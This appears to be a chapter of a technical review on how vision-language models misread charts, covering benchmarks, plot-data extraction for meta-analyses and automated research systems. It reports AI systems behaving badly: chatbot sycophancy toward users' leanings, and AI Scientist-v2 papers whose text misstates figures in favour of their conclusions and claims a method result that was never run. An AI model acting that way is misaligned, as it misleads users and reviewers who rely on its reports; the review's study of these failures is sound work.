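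A model may give the answer it expects because it cannot see the detail that contradicts it, or it may see the detail and give the expected answer anyway. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models up to 32 solved examples before the question, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5". The examples add no information about the image in question, so they should not help a model that cannot count legs. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on images that contradict expectations and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. Many of its earlier errors therefore came from relying on expectation instead of detail it could see. The smallest models gained much less, which suggests that they also had trouble seeing the detail.

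### When the image wins

Other experiments have found the opposite, that the image overrides what the model learned in training. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured and resized everyday objects in photographs, for example making a strawberry blue. Three open models with about 7 billion parameters each correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the object in the picture. But when the researchers showed the blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are, or asked similar questions about other recoloured objects, the models often gave the colour in the picture. Their accuracy on these questions therefore fell to 38–47%, from 84–87% with ordinary pictures.

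Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, report a similar result for unfinished sentences. Two open models completed "The wolf is howling at the" with "moon" when given only the text, but "sun" became more likely when they were also shown a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. Across more than 400 such sentences, the share of completions based on common knowledge fell to 27% in one model and 24% in the other. These figures do not show how often pictures override common knowledge in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the sentences to create this conflict and kept only those where the models needed the picture to give the unusual answer.

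Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the cause inside five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text or image to another. The models were shown a picture of a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. When they correctly answered "red", switching off 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads changed the answer to the visible colour in 68% to 96% of cases. When the question was about the picture itself, switching off the same heads changed at most 7.5% of answers. This suggests that the models answer from the picture by default and need a specific mechanism to draw on stored knowledge.

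The analysis behind that conclusion includes only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly. It therefore leaves out every case in which the model's knowledge wrongly overrode the image, and those are the errors that matter for charts.

The two sets of results may differ because some details are harder to see than others. The colour of a large strawberry is obvious, whereas counting legs or following an arrow through a diagram takes more care. Ma and colleagues likewise found that images corrected expectations most easily for physical properties.

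A standard formula from statistics describes how this could work. Suppose a reader has a rough visual estimate V, whose errors have a standard deviation of s, and an expectation P, which typically misses the truth by e. If the two errors are independent and lean neither way, the most accurate way to combine them is

R = (1 − w) × V + w × P, where w = s² / (s² + e²).

The ratio for directional error then equals w on average. If the expectation is typically off by 4 points and the visual estimate by 2, w is 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2. If the chart is clear enough to read within half a point, w is less than 0.02. None of these experiments tested whether models follow the formula, but if they do, that would explain why expectations matter more on crowded or unlabelled charts than on charts with printed values.

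Leaning toward the expected conclusion can therefore make individual readings more accurate on average. It is still a problem for decision makers, who consult a figure to check whether their expectation is right. An official who thinks the fertiliser limit works, and then reads a summary based partly on the same belief, counts that belief twice. The harm is greatest when the figure differs from what was expected.

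### False captions and false premises

In the same benchmark that blurred labels, Oamen and colleagues tested how far the text around a figure can mislead a model. They rewrote the captions of 100 figures to include two or three plausible but false claims each, then asked the models to describe the figures. The score is the share of false claims for which the description followed the image rather than the caption.

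They also asked questions with false premises. Some gave a number that was off by 20% to 30% and asked the model to compare it with another value in the chart. For example, one question assumes that a method made about 20 errors, when the chart shows 14. Others mentioned something not in the chart, such as a line marking an acceptable level of errors. A model scored 1 for rejecting the premise, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for accepting it.

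| Model | False captions | Wrong numbers | Elements that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Phi-4 Multimodal repeated 95% of the false claims in the captions, so its descriptions mostly restated the caption. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 repeated 11%. Even at that lower rate, if the errors were independent, at least one false claim would appear in the descriptions of 21% of figures with two such claims and 30% of figures with three.

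GPT-5.2 did as well as Gemini on captions but worse on wrong numbers in users' questions. The model may give more weight to a user's question than to a caption, or the question may draw less attention to the part of the chart that contradicts it. GPT-5.2's good record on unanswerable questions therefore does not mean it will detect a false statement in an answerable one.

An overall quality score can hide the errors that false captions cause. On the same 100 figures, GPT-5.2's descriptions scored 91.3 out of 100 with the false captions and 89.6 with no caption. The true parts of the captions helped the model mention more of each chart, which outweighed the false claims it repeated. An organisation that tested only overall quality could conclude that any caption is better than none.

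These tests show that surrounding text can push a description toward a false conclusion, but they do not measure how far the description moves, as a fraction of the gap between the true and suggested values. If the chart shows 14 and the question suggests 20, an answer that treats the value as 16 has moved a third of the way. A scale that sorts answers into rejecting, hedging and accepting does not record the size of that shift.

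Captions in real reports are also rarely false. More often, they are accurate but use strong words for a small change. A model that wouldn't repeat a caption contradicting the chart may still repeat those words, since no value in the chart proves them wrong. A test of this would keep the numbers in the caption correct and vary only the wording.

### What the user wants to hear

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. An adviser who writes "I hope this shows that our policy worked" might therefore receive a more favourable reading of a chart than one who asks a neutral question. The false premises in the last test exert similar pressure, but they do not reveal which answer the user would prefer. A model that accepts "about 20 errors" may just be relying on the user's reading of the chart.

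Experiments with text conversations give some idea of what to expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or whether to support a public policy. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and a control group did not.

The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. Across all 30 types of decision, it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet on average, the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because the chatbot also supplied useful information. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann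 surveyed had predicted the gap would grow.

When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap between how often it raised supporting and opposing arguments doubled to 59 points. The benefit largely disappeared, and people's choices ended up about as far apart as without any conversation. So sycophancy did affect decisions, but useful information offset its effect.

This result may not carry over to a chart summary. In a conversation, a person can weigh an opposing argument even if the chatbot mentions it only briefly, but an official who receives one sentence about a chart has no opposing argument to weigh. However, a chart limits what the model can plausibly say more than an open question about investments does. The most likely effect is that the model reports correct numbers but picks those that the user will like.

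### The same chart for different countries

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) found selection of this kind in *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, in an experiment that changed only the name of a country. They chose 100 charts on subjects such as the economy and health, and removed country names from the images. They then told six models that each chart was about a particular country, using 60 countries in turn, and asked for a summary and an opinion. Two other models rated how positive each response was from 1 to 10. Their ratings agreed closely with each other and with those of three people who rated a sample of 150 responses.

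One chart shows unemployment fluctuating slightly but falling overall. Gemini 1.5 Flash emphasised the fall and praised the government when the prompt named Australia, but focused on the fluctuations and called them alarming when the prompt named South Sudan.

The 60 countries form 1,770 pairs. For each pair, the researchers tested whether one country received significantly more positive responses than the other for the same charts. If the country's name made no difference, about 5% of pairs would still show a significant difference by chance.

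| Model | Pairs of countries with a significant difference | High-income countries described more positively than low-income ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5% | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28.5% | Yes |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 28.3% | Yes |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 26.5% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.1% | No significant difference |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 14.6% | No significant difference |

The prompt names the country, but the model's idea of what South Sudan is like comes from training, so both sources of expectation contribute. The effect is on tone and emphasis, and the study did not check whether the models misread values. A response about South Sudan could be gloomy even if every number in it were correct, in which case the ratio would be 0 for each number and a check of the values would find no errors.

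Some differences in tone may also be justified, because the prompt asked for an opinion and a falling birth rate can have different consequences in a country with an ageing population than in one with a very young one. Differences in tone are harder to justify for the unemployment chart, where the models had no evidence that the same small fluctuations were worse in one country. A stricter test would ask for a description without an opinion, since officials usually want this from a chart.

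Mahbub and colleagues tried to reduce the differences by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the country was working very hard to improve. The share of pairs with a significant difference fell for four models, with the largest drop for GPT-4o-mini, from 44.5% to 24.2%. It rose for Claude 3 Haiku, from 28.5% to 37.2%, and for Qwen2-VL. The added sentence also replaces one unsupported expectation with another, because the chart does not show how hard the country is working. All six models are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

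### An experiment on policy figures

The best-established source of directional error in reading charts is the surrounding text. False captions and premises changed the answers of every model tested, mildly in Gemini 3.1 Pro and severely in small open models. Expectations from training clearly override images of objects and scenes in models up to GPT-5.5. The evidence that this also happens with charts, which comes from outdated predictions by GPT-5.4 and similar models, is only suggestive. Country names changed the tone of summaries by older models. The evidence on whether users' wishes influence answers comes from text conversations. None of these studies includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5.

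No experiment has yet measured how far expectations pull models' readings of the kind of figure that officials use. Such an experiment could start with charts from official statistics published after the models' training ended. Researchers would show each model the title and axis labels without the data and ask what value it expects, which gives P. They would then redraw the charts so that the true value is above P in half of them and below P in the other half, and ask the model to read them.

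Each chart would appear with neutral text, with text that states the expected result, and with a message from a user who hopes for that result. Comparing errors in the neutral version with errors in the other two would show how much the text and the user add to the effect of the model's own expectation. The charts should range from ones with printed values to ones that require estimating between ticks, since the bias toward the expected result probably grows as charts get harder to read.

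Such an experiment could be small. Suppose the expectation differs from the truth by 10 points on each chart and the model's readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 3 points. With n independent charts, the standard error of the slope b is 3 / (10 × √n). Researchers would need about 70 charts to have an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.1 at the usual 5% threshold, and about 280 for a slope of 0.05, which moves a reading by half a point.

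Checking only the values that models read from charts would miss the kind of slant that appeared in the summaries for Australia and South Sudan. The models should therefore also write a short summary of each chart. People who have not seen the chart would then use the summary to estimate the value and say whether the policy seems to have worked. If their estimates lean toward the expected result even though the numbers in the summaries are correct, the slant comes from what the model included or left out.

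## Misread values in literature reviews

A meta-analysis, the part of a systematic review that combines study results into one estimate, may need numbers that appear only in graphs. *The development and evaluation of an online application* (Cramond, O'Mara-Eves and colleagues, 2019) calls this commonplace in animal research and mentions reviewers who hold a ruler against the page to read off values. In one of its examples, a review of clinical trials on nerve pain needed data from 229 trials, and the matching animal review needed data from about 6,000 studies.

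*Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots* (Polak and Morgan, 2025) cites studies showing that measuring one plot by hand takes up to 15 minutes on average. At that rate, measuring one plot from each of 6,000 studies would take 1,500 hours. Reviewers can also ask a study's authors for the data. In a survey of 376 review authors reported in *Methodological steps used by authors of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, 56% did this, and only about a fifth used software to measure points in figures. A model that reads plots in minutes could save a lot of work, but its errors would enter the review's combined estimate.

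### How one error bar can change a pooled result

Most meta-analyses give more weight to more precise studies. If study i found an effect yᵢ with a standard error sᵢ, its weight and the pooled effect are

wᵢ = 1 / sᵢ² and pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose the measured improvement in patients is 6 points in one trial and 0 in another, both with a standard error of 2. Each trial has a weight of 1 / 2² = 0.25, so the pooled effect is 3.

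The first trial had 25 participants, and its chart shows a dot at 6 with a bar extending 2 points to each side. A model reads both numbers correctly but mistakes the bar, which shows the standard error, for a standard deviation. The reviewer, or the software, then divides 2 by √25 to get a standard error of 0.4. This gives the trial a weight of 1 / 0.4² = 6.25, which is 25 times too high, and the pooled effect becomes (6.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 0) / 6.5, or about 5.8. The table compares this mistake with two others.

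| Reading of the first trial | Its weight | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.8 |
| Effect read as 7 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.7 to 6.3 |
| Before and after swapped | 0.25 | −3.0 | −5.8 to −0.2 |
| Standard error taken for a standard deviation | 6.25 | 5.8 | 5.0 to 6.5 |

In the last row, the second trial has almost no influence, and the result looks much more precise than it is. Measuring the bar again would not help, because its length really is 2.

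Some reviews use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between trials and adds an estimate of this variation to each squared standard error. With a common way of estimating the variation, the mistake changes the pooled effect in the example only from 3 to about 3.3, because the two trials disagree so much that the added variation is larger than either squared standard error. When trials agree closely, the added variation is small and gives little protection against the mistake.

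Reviewers have mistaken standard errors for standard deviations in published work. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* describes an example from a meta-analysis of strength training. In one included study, the weight participants could squat rose from 123 to 148 kg. The reviewers meant to divide the gain by the standard deviation, 7.7 kg, but used the standard error, 1.7 kg, and so reported an effect of 14.1 standard deviations instead of 3.1. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, cites a review of meta-analyses in which this was the most common statistical error. A random-effects model would not correct it, because the mistake changes the study's effect size as well as its weight in the meta-analysis.

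### Reading values from published plots

Polak and Morgan built PlotExtract, a method in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracts data from plots and checks its own work. The model first lists a plot's data points, or indicates that it can't extract any. It then writes code to redraw the plot from those points. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. In a new conversation, it compares the original and redrawn plots to check whether they show the same data.

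The researchers tested the method on 50 randomly chosen plots from research papers, using hand-measured points as the correct answers. On the plots the method accepted, precision (the share of extracted points that matched a real one) was over 90%. The average position error was 2.8% of the data's range horizontally and 2.4% vertically, and stayed below 5% when they compared whole curves. All the accepted plots were readable, but the method rejected 18% of the readable ones.

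Polak and Morgan paired each extracted point with the nearest available real one, however far away it was, so precision mainly measures how often the model added points that did not exist. It does not mean that 90% of the values were correct. The position error is more useful to a reviewer. In a plot whose values span 100 units, errors of 2.4 units in opposite directions would turn a difference of 6 between two groups into 1.2 or 10.8.

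Many of the errors made the data look more regular than it was. For example, if the points in a plot were at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.1, 5 and 6, the model often reported the fifth as 4.

Sherki, Merkulov and colleagues (2025), in *PERELMAN*, used models to repeat part of a hand-compiled meta-analysis of a battery material. Of the values they needed from 24 papers, 70% were in charts, 29% in text and 1% in tables. An early version of their system correctly extracted 86% of the values in text but only 34.6% of those in charts, which made charts the main bottleneck.

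Many failures occurred because the prompt didn't explain what to look for. With a general prompt, the Qwen3-VL model found the discharge capacity (how much charge the battery delivers) in under 5% of the charts. This rose to 81% when the model received only the right chart, cropped, and a prompt that explained the quantity and where an expert would look for it on such plots. For Coulombic efficiency, the ratio of charge delivered to charge put in, the rate rose from 0% to 36%. The complete system had to find and crop the charts itself, which it did successfully 62.5% of the time, and it got 58% of the capacities and 33% of the efficiencies right.

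*PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that used newer models and real biology figures. The figures came from preprints whose authors had published the underlying data, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's reading of the image. The test asked 16 models 1,119 questions, such as how high a certain bar was, and every model gave a number for every question. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 87.5% of its answers within 5% of the true value and 73.8% within 2%.

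Models often gave the value of a tick mark when the true value lay between or beyond the ticks. For one bar that ended at 4.99, past the last labelled tick, eight of the 16 models answered 4. On logarithmic axes, the models generally recognised the scale but misjudged positions between ticks. One read 252.59 as 300, 19% too high.

A model can also read a figure correctly and still give the reviewer a wrong number if the figure doesn't match its own published data. Zhang and colleagues found eight such figures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reading agreed with the figure each time. In one, a bar ended at about 7.7, but the published value was 8.28.

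*From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) reports 83% accuracy for values a model took from figures in materials science papers. In one case, the model misread the multiplier in the small print of an axis title, which can make every value on the axis wrong by a factor of ten or more. According to *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026), users easily spot structural errors in an extracted table, such as a missing column, but find wrong numbers much harder to detect.

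A model can also score well on a test while swapping groups. *PlotPick* tested nine models on computer-drawn charts, and they scored 79% to 96%. The scoring checked whether the right numbers appeared in the table but not which series they belonged to. A model that swapped the treated and control groups would lose no points, even though the swap would reverse the sign of the trial's effect.

### Rebuilding patient records from survival curves

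Cancer trials often report survival as a Kaplan–Meier curve and rarely release the records of individual patients. Reviewers can reconstruct approximate records from the curve because it drops each time someone dies. If n patients are still under observation and the curve falls from S₁ to S₂, the number of deaths is

d = n × (1 − S₂ / S₁).

If a survival curve falls from 80% to 76.8% while 50 patients are under observation, two of them have died. A model that misreads the lower value as 75.8% would calculate 2.6 deaths, which rounds to three. Patients who leave the study alive reduce the number under observation without lowering the curve, so reviewers also need the table of numbers at risk that many journals print below the figure.

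Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Figure format and the accuracy of AI-assisted reconstruction of Kaplan–Meier survival data*, tested how accurately Claude Opus 5.5 can reconstruct patient survival data from published curves when it can run code. They simulated 64 trials with two groups of 100 or 1,000 patients each, so they knew every patient's true record. They gave the model each figure twice, once as a PDF with the curves stored as exact lines and once as a 1,800 × 1,350 pixel image.

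The reconstructed curves differed from the true ones by an average of 0.1 percentage points over 24 months when the model worked from images, and by 0.00003 points when it worked from the PDFs. The PDF gave the smaller error in all 64 trials, but the errors from images were also tiny in practice. Their average effect on the logarithm of the hazard ratio was 0.0027, which would change a ratio of 0.75 to about 0.752. In a trial with 100 patients per group, chance alone gives that logarithm a standard error of at least 0.14, which is about 50 times as large.

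Two image sessions produced no patient records and one PDF session failed before the model received a request, so the researchers replaced all three. The instructions allowed two revisions, but the model made more in 12 of the first 62 completed image sessions. Without those 12 sessions, the difference between the formats was almost the same, at 0.09 points. The results therefore apply when the model can exceed the revision limit and the user repeats failed runs.

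Li and colleagues found that removing the small marks that show when patients left a study led to wrong death counts, even though the extracted survival curves remained almost exact. Death counts from PDFs were right in 28 of 32 trials without the marks, compared with all 32 with them. The researchers warn that published figures may have overlapping lines or incomplete risk tables, and that accuracy on such figures still needs testing.

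Ke, Zelterman and colleagues (2026), in *StochIKM*, used GPT-5 on 53 published survival figures from 28 cancer trials. They traced 104 of 108 curves. The other four were in one figure where pairs of curves had the same colour and differed only in line style. After tracing a curve, their program searches for sets of patient records that fit the curve, the numbers at risk and any median survival printed in the paper.

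The medians it produced were off by at most 0.91 months, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5 read the curves well, because the program rejects records that do not fit the printed median unless it finds no other solution. The failure rate is also unclear. According to one passage in the preprint, the program found a solution for every curve the researchers could trace, but according to another, it found none for 15 of 101.

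### When the figure stores exact coordinates

Li and colleagues' PDFs gave better results because they contained vector figures. A vector figure stores instructions such as "draw a marker at this position", which a program can read without analyzing an image. Suppose the ticks for 0 and 100 are stored at positions 50 and 250, and a marker is stored at 142.36. The marker's value is (142.36 − 50) / 200 × 100 = 46.18. In an image, the same marker is a blurred patch several pixels wide.

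Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, calculate that this method recovers values to three or four significant figures. The positions stored in the file are often more exact, but the precision of the results is limited mainly by how precisely a program can work out the scale from the tick marks and their labels. They also recovered the values from the figure behind the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for how large to make a language model and how much data to train it on, and used them to reproduce a published correction to the law's confidence interval. Vector files can also reveal points hidden behind others (*Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature*, 2022).

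A screenshot loses all this information, and saving the screenshot as a PDF does not restore it. When Li and colleagues put their images inside PDFs, the average error was again 0.1 points. Reducing the resolution to a third of the original more than doubled the error, and compressing the smaller image as a JPEG increased it further.

The positions stored in a vector figure help only if the software reads them. A chatbot that receives each PDF page as an image and extracted text has to read the figure as it would any other image. The format also does not always matter much. Li and colleagues cite a study by Everest and colleagues, who used digitizing software on survival curves from 39 published cancer trials and compared the results with the original patient data. The accuracy of their estimates of average survival time generally had no association with whether the figure was a vector or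 an image.

### Why these results look better than benchmark scores

An average curve error of 0.1 points seems hard to reconcile with Chartography, where the best models got just over 70% of the questions right. Easier figures explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues drew all of their figures themselves, each with two clearly separate curves and a complete risk table. Zhang and colleagues preferred figures with large, uncrowded marks, and Polak and Morgan measured errors only on plots that their method had accepted.

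Models also read values from figures much more accurately when they can use code. In a second test on 500 questions, Zhang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 work as an agent with the paper's full text and figures. It took about 26 steps per question, cropping and enlarging the panel and usually measuring positions in pixels. It got 90.0% of the answers within 5%, compared with 74.4% in the main test, where it had to answer from one look. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the agent also had the paper's text and different image sizes. The extra steps cost about 41 cents per question. When the agent had the source tables instead of the figures, it got 97.4% right for 11 cents per question.

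Models in these studies could often correct themselves by fixing code or comparing a redrawn curve with the original, whereas most benchmarks allow only one answer. The task was also narrow. A system for survival curves can use the fact that the line always starts at 100% and never rises, but a benchmark question may concern any kind of chart.

Li and colleagues averaged the gap between two curves over 24 months. At the point where the curves differed most, the gap averaged 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points, partly because a small shift in the timing of a drop briefly creates a large gap. A review that needs only the share of patients alive at 12 months could therefore be off by more than the 24-month average.

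### Comparison with people and with text

People also misread graphs. Cramond and colleagues asked ten people to extract data from 23 graphs, and counted a data point as accurate enough if at least 80% of them came within a twentieth of the distance between two ticks. Participants met this standard for 41% of the points with their usual methods, such as on-screen rulers, and for 70% with a tool that let them mark the axes and click on each point. *PlotPick* cites another study, in which two people's readings agreed with the original trial data on 66% and 69% of values by eye, and on 75% and 73% with software.

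Zhang and colleagues' work allows a rough comparison of people and a model on nearly the same figures. To check the questions, reviewers measured the values with point-and-click software and came within 2% of the expected answer for at least 1,074 of the 1,205 candidates (89%). GPT-5.6 Sol came within 2% for 73.8% of the questions that remained after the check. The reviewers had a measuring tool and may have known the expected answer, while the model saw the image only once and had no tool. The comparison suggests that careful people with good tools were still more precise than a model without any, but it doesn't cover models that can measure.

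Human reviewers make other errors besides misreading graphs. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes a study that rechecked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two effects was off by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers recalculated ten of these meta-analyses, and in seven the pooled effect was also off by more than that amount. Experience hardly helped, since novices and experts both made errors in about a quarter of the data. Another study found errors in half of the reviews it checked, but its researchers judged that none changed a review's conclusions.

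Polak and Morgan, Sherki and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues scored individual values, so their results do not show how often a model's errors would change a pooled effect. *MacAma*, an AI system for meta-analysis, avoids that risk by having people measure the values and error bars in figures, while the system searches for studies and extracts text.

Models also make errors when they extract information from text. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* reports that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, extracted 80% to 91% of the information correctly from 43 psychology papers. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, gave four models the text of 91 papers and found that 46.5% to 56.4% of their answers exactly matched those of experts. The models got about 90% right on simple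 items such as the year, but at most 15.5% right on items that required judgement or information from several sections. Exact matching rejects some correct answers because they are worded differently.

Results are harder to extract than background facts. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on sepsis trials. The models extracted 82% to 92% of background items without errors, compared with 28% to 81% of outcomes. Most of the outcome errors were values the models left out.

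Models therefore seem to have trouble finding and choosing the right number in text as well as in charts. Text at least contains exact values, so a model that finds the right sentence does not have to estimate. Some tools, such as OpenExtract (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), read only the text of a paper. They cannot misread a figure, but they miss any result that appears only in one.

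## Misread figures in automated research

In a literature review, a person usually decides which figures matter and what to do with the numbers, but an automated research system can make both decisions itself. It may read published plots to find an idea, use plots of its own results to choose the next experiment, and describe those plots in a paper that another model reviews.

Some automated research systems do not read published plots. The system described in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) looks for ideas in the text of an earlier paper. Systems that do read plots face the same extraction errors that reviewers face. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) warns that models can correctly read the axes, legend and trend of a crowded plot and still omit or invent data points.

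### How AI Scientist-v2 uses its plots

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe a system from the company Sakana AI that carries out machine learning research and writes it up. It works in these steps:

1. A language model proposes an idea and searches the literature for similar work.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the code for an experiment. The system runs it and saves the results in data files.
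3. Another script draws plots from those files.
4. GPT-4o criticises the plots. If it finds a fault, such as a missing legend or a misleading design, the system marks the experiment as buggy and may try to repair it later.
5. A language model compares the experiments that passed, using their scores, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The system develops the most promising ones further.
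6. A language model writes the paper from summaries of the experiments, the plotting code and a vision model's descriptions of the figures.
7. GPT-4o compares each figure with its caption and with the passages that mention it, and the writing model revises the paper.

A misreading has different effects at different steps. In step 4, if GPT-4o reports a fault that doesn't exist, the system may use some of its limited number of runs to repair a sound experiment. In step 6, an incorrect description of a figure can go straight into the paper.

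*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system now uses newer models for ideas (OpenAI's o3) and code (Claude Sonnet 4), but still uses GPT-4o to read figures because it is cheap. GPT-4o got fewer than half of CharXiv's reasoning questions right.

### Wrong statements about figures in three papers

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. They also annotated all three papers and found several statements that contradicted the figures.

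| Subject of the paper | What the text reports | What the figure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in training data | Accuracy is about 85% when all labels are right | About 75% |
| Wrong labels in training data | Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, reaches 0.35 | 0.23 or 0.24 |
| Generalising to new sums (the accepted paper) | Adding an attention mechanism leaves accuracy about the same | Accuracy is much higher, at 100% |

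All three errors favour the conclusion of the paper they appear in. The first paper argues that wrong labels do harm, and reports that accuracy falls to around 60% when half the labels are wrong. Misreading the starting accuracy as 85% makes the drop 25 points instead of 15. The second paper argues that its task is hard for neural networks, and a score of 100% would undermine that claim. The annotators remarked that the caption of that figure seemed strongly influenced by the conclusion in the text. Three errors are too few to establish a pattern, but they are in the same direction as the errors that false captions cause.

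The annotations don't show where the wrong numbers came from. The vision model may have misread the plots, or the writing model may have made the numbers up. The first paper also reports that temperature scaling, a correction method, slightly reduced the calibration error. The system had written the code for this method but never used it, so that claim could not have come from a plot.

GPT-4o checked the captions but did not prevent the error about the attention mechanism. The system also printed some plots twice, possibly because the checker missed duplicates that had a different vertical scale. The workshop's reviewers scored the accepted paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Neither of the two published reviews mentions the attention result, which was in the appendix.

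Miyai and colleagues built their system on AI Scientist-v2. When they checked the papers it produced, they also found that two reported results that were not evident from the figures.

### Plots that guide the next measurement

Quantum computers store information in qubits, whose settings drift and so need frequent adjustment. An engineer takes a measurement, looks at the plot and decides whether to accept the result, repeat the measurement or change a setting. Researchers have begun to give this job to AI agents.

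*QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 243 cases from 22 kinds of calibration experiment, with 186 cases from simulations and 57 from real hardware. For each case, a model had to describe the plot, classify the outcome, explain what it implied, judge whether a fitted curve was reliable, extract values and diagnose the status of the experiment. The scores in the table are out of 100.

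| Model | Description | Extracted values | Diagnosis | Diagnosis after labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 71.5 | 71.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.8 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9 | 64.3 | 61.3 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 68.3 | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.1 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 42.4 |

Without examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 72.3 across the six questions, the highest of the general models. A model that NVIDIA trained for this task averaged 74.7.

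In 85% of wrong diagnoses, the model reported a success when the experiment had failed. Some of this is inevitable because most of the cases are failures. But if an experiment had one kind of success and four kinds of failure, all equally common, a model that picked its wrong answers at random would report success in only 20% of its errors. The prompts also explained what a successful result looks like, which may have made models more likely to report one, though the study did not test this.

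In one qubit calibration, the correct setting is the point where two fitted lines cross, but the data were random scatter and the lines were nearly flat. GPT-5.4 judged the fit unreliable. When asked for the setting in a separate conversation, it gave −0.0117, and in another it called the calibration a success. An agent that passed only the last two answers to its next step would adjust the qubit to a value taken from noise.

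Giving Claude Opus 4.6 one labelled example of each possible diagnosis raised its score by 28.9 points. This suggests that the model could detect the relevant features but lacked a reference for what a failure looks like. The examples came from the same benchmark as the test plots and may closely resemble them, so the gain could be smaller for a fault that a laboratory has not seen before. Several open models, including all those in the Qwen3.5 family, did worse on diagnosis with examples than without.

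### Laboratory images and plots

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tests models on images that life scientists interpret at work. Its 161 tasks cover gels, cell counts, maps of DNA, evolutionary trees and flow cytometry plots, which show how cells scatter light or glow. In one task, a model has to find the difference between the highest and lowest yield of a certain type of cell by reading several plots and correcting each value for background.

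GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with 26.5% of answers correct over three runs. The best score in any field was 43.5%, on evolutionary trees, and the best on counting cells was 21.7%. Experts took an average of 16 minutes to answer a task and justify the answer. Lau and colleagues describe the tasks as straightforward for specialists but report no human score. Such a score would have been high by design, because they kept a task only if experts agreed on its answer.

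Between 83% and 93% of each model's failures came from reading or interpreting the image. Miscounting and mismeasuring were the most common, at 28% to 42% of failures. Calculation errors made up 4% to 11%, and invented findings at most 4.3%. A language model assigned one main cause to each failure, and an error counted as a calculation error only if the tested model had first found the right values. If a model misread a value and then miscalculated, only the misreading would count. The results show that reading is the first obstacle, but not whether the models would calculate correctly if they read the values correctly.

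This seems to conflict with QCalEval, where models described plots well but struggled to interpret them. However, the two benchmarks separate reading from interpretation differently. QCalEval's description question asks for the axes and main features, not an exact count. VIALS also counts misunderstanding a plot's conventions as a reading error, whereas Cao and colleagues would attribute many such mistakes to a lack of expert knowledge.

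### Ten readings in a row

Suppose an agent has to read ten plots correctly to reach the right conclusion, and each reading has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or about 60%.

To get all ten right 95% of the time, the agent would need to be right on 99.5% of single readings.

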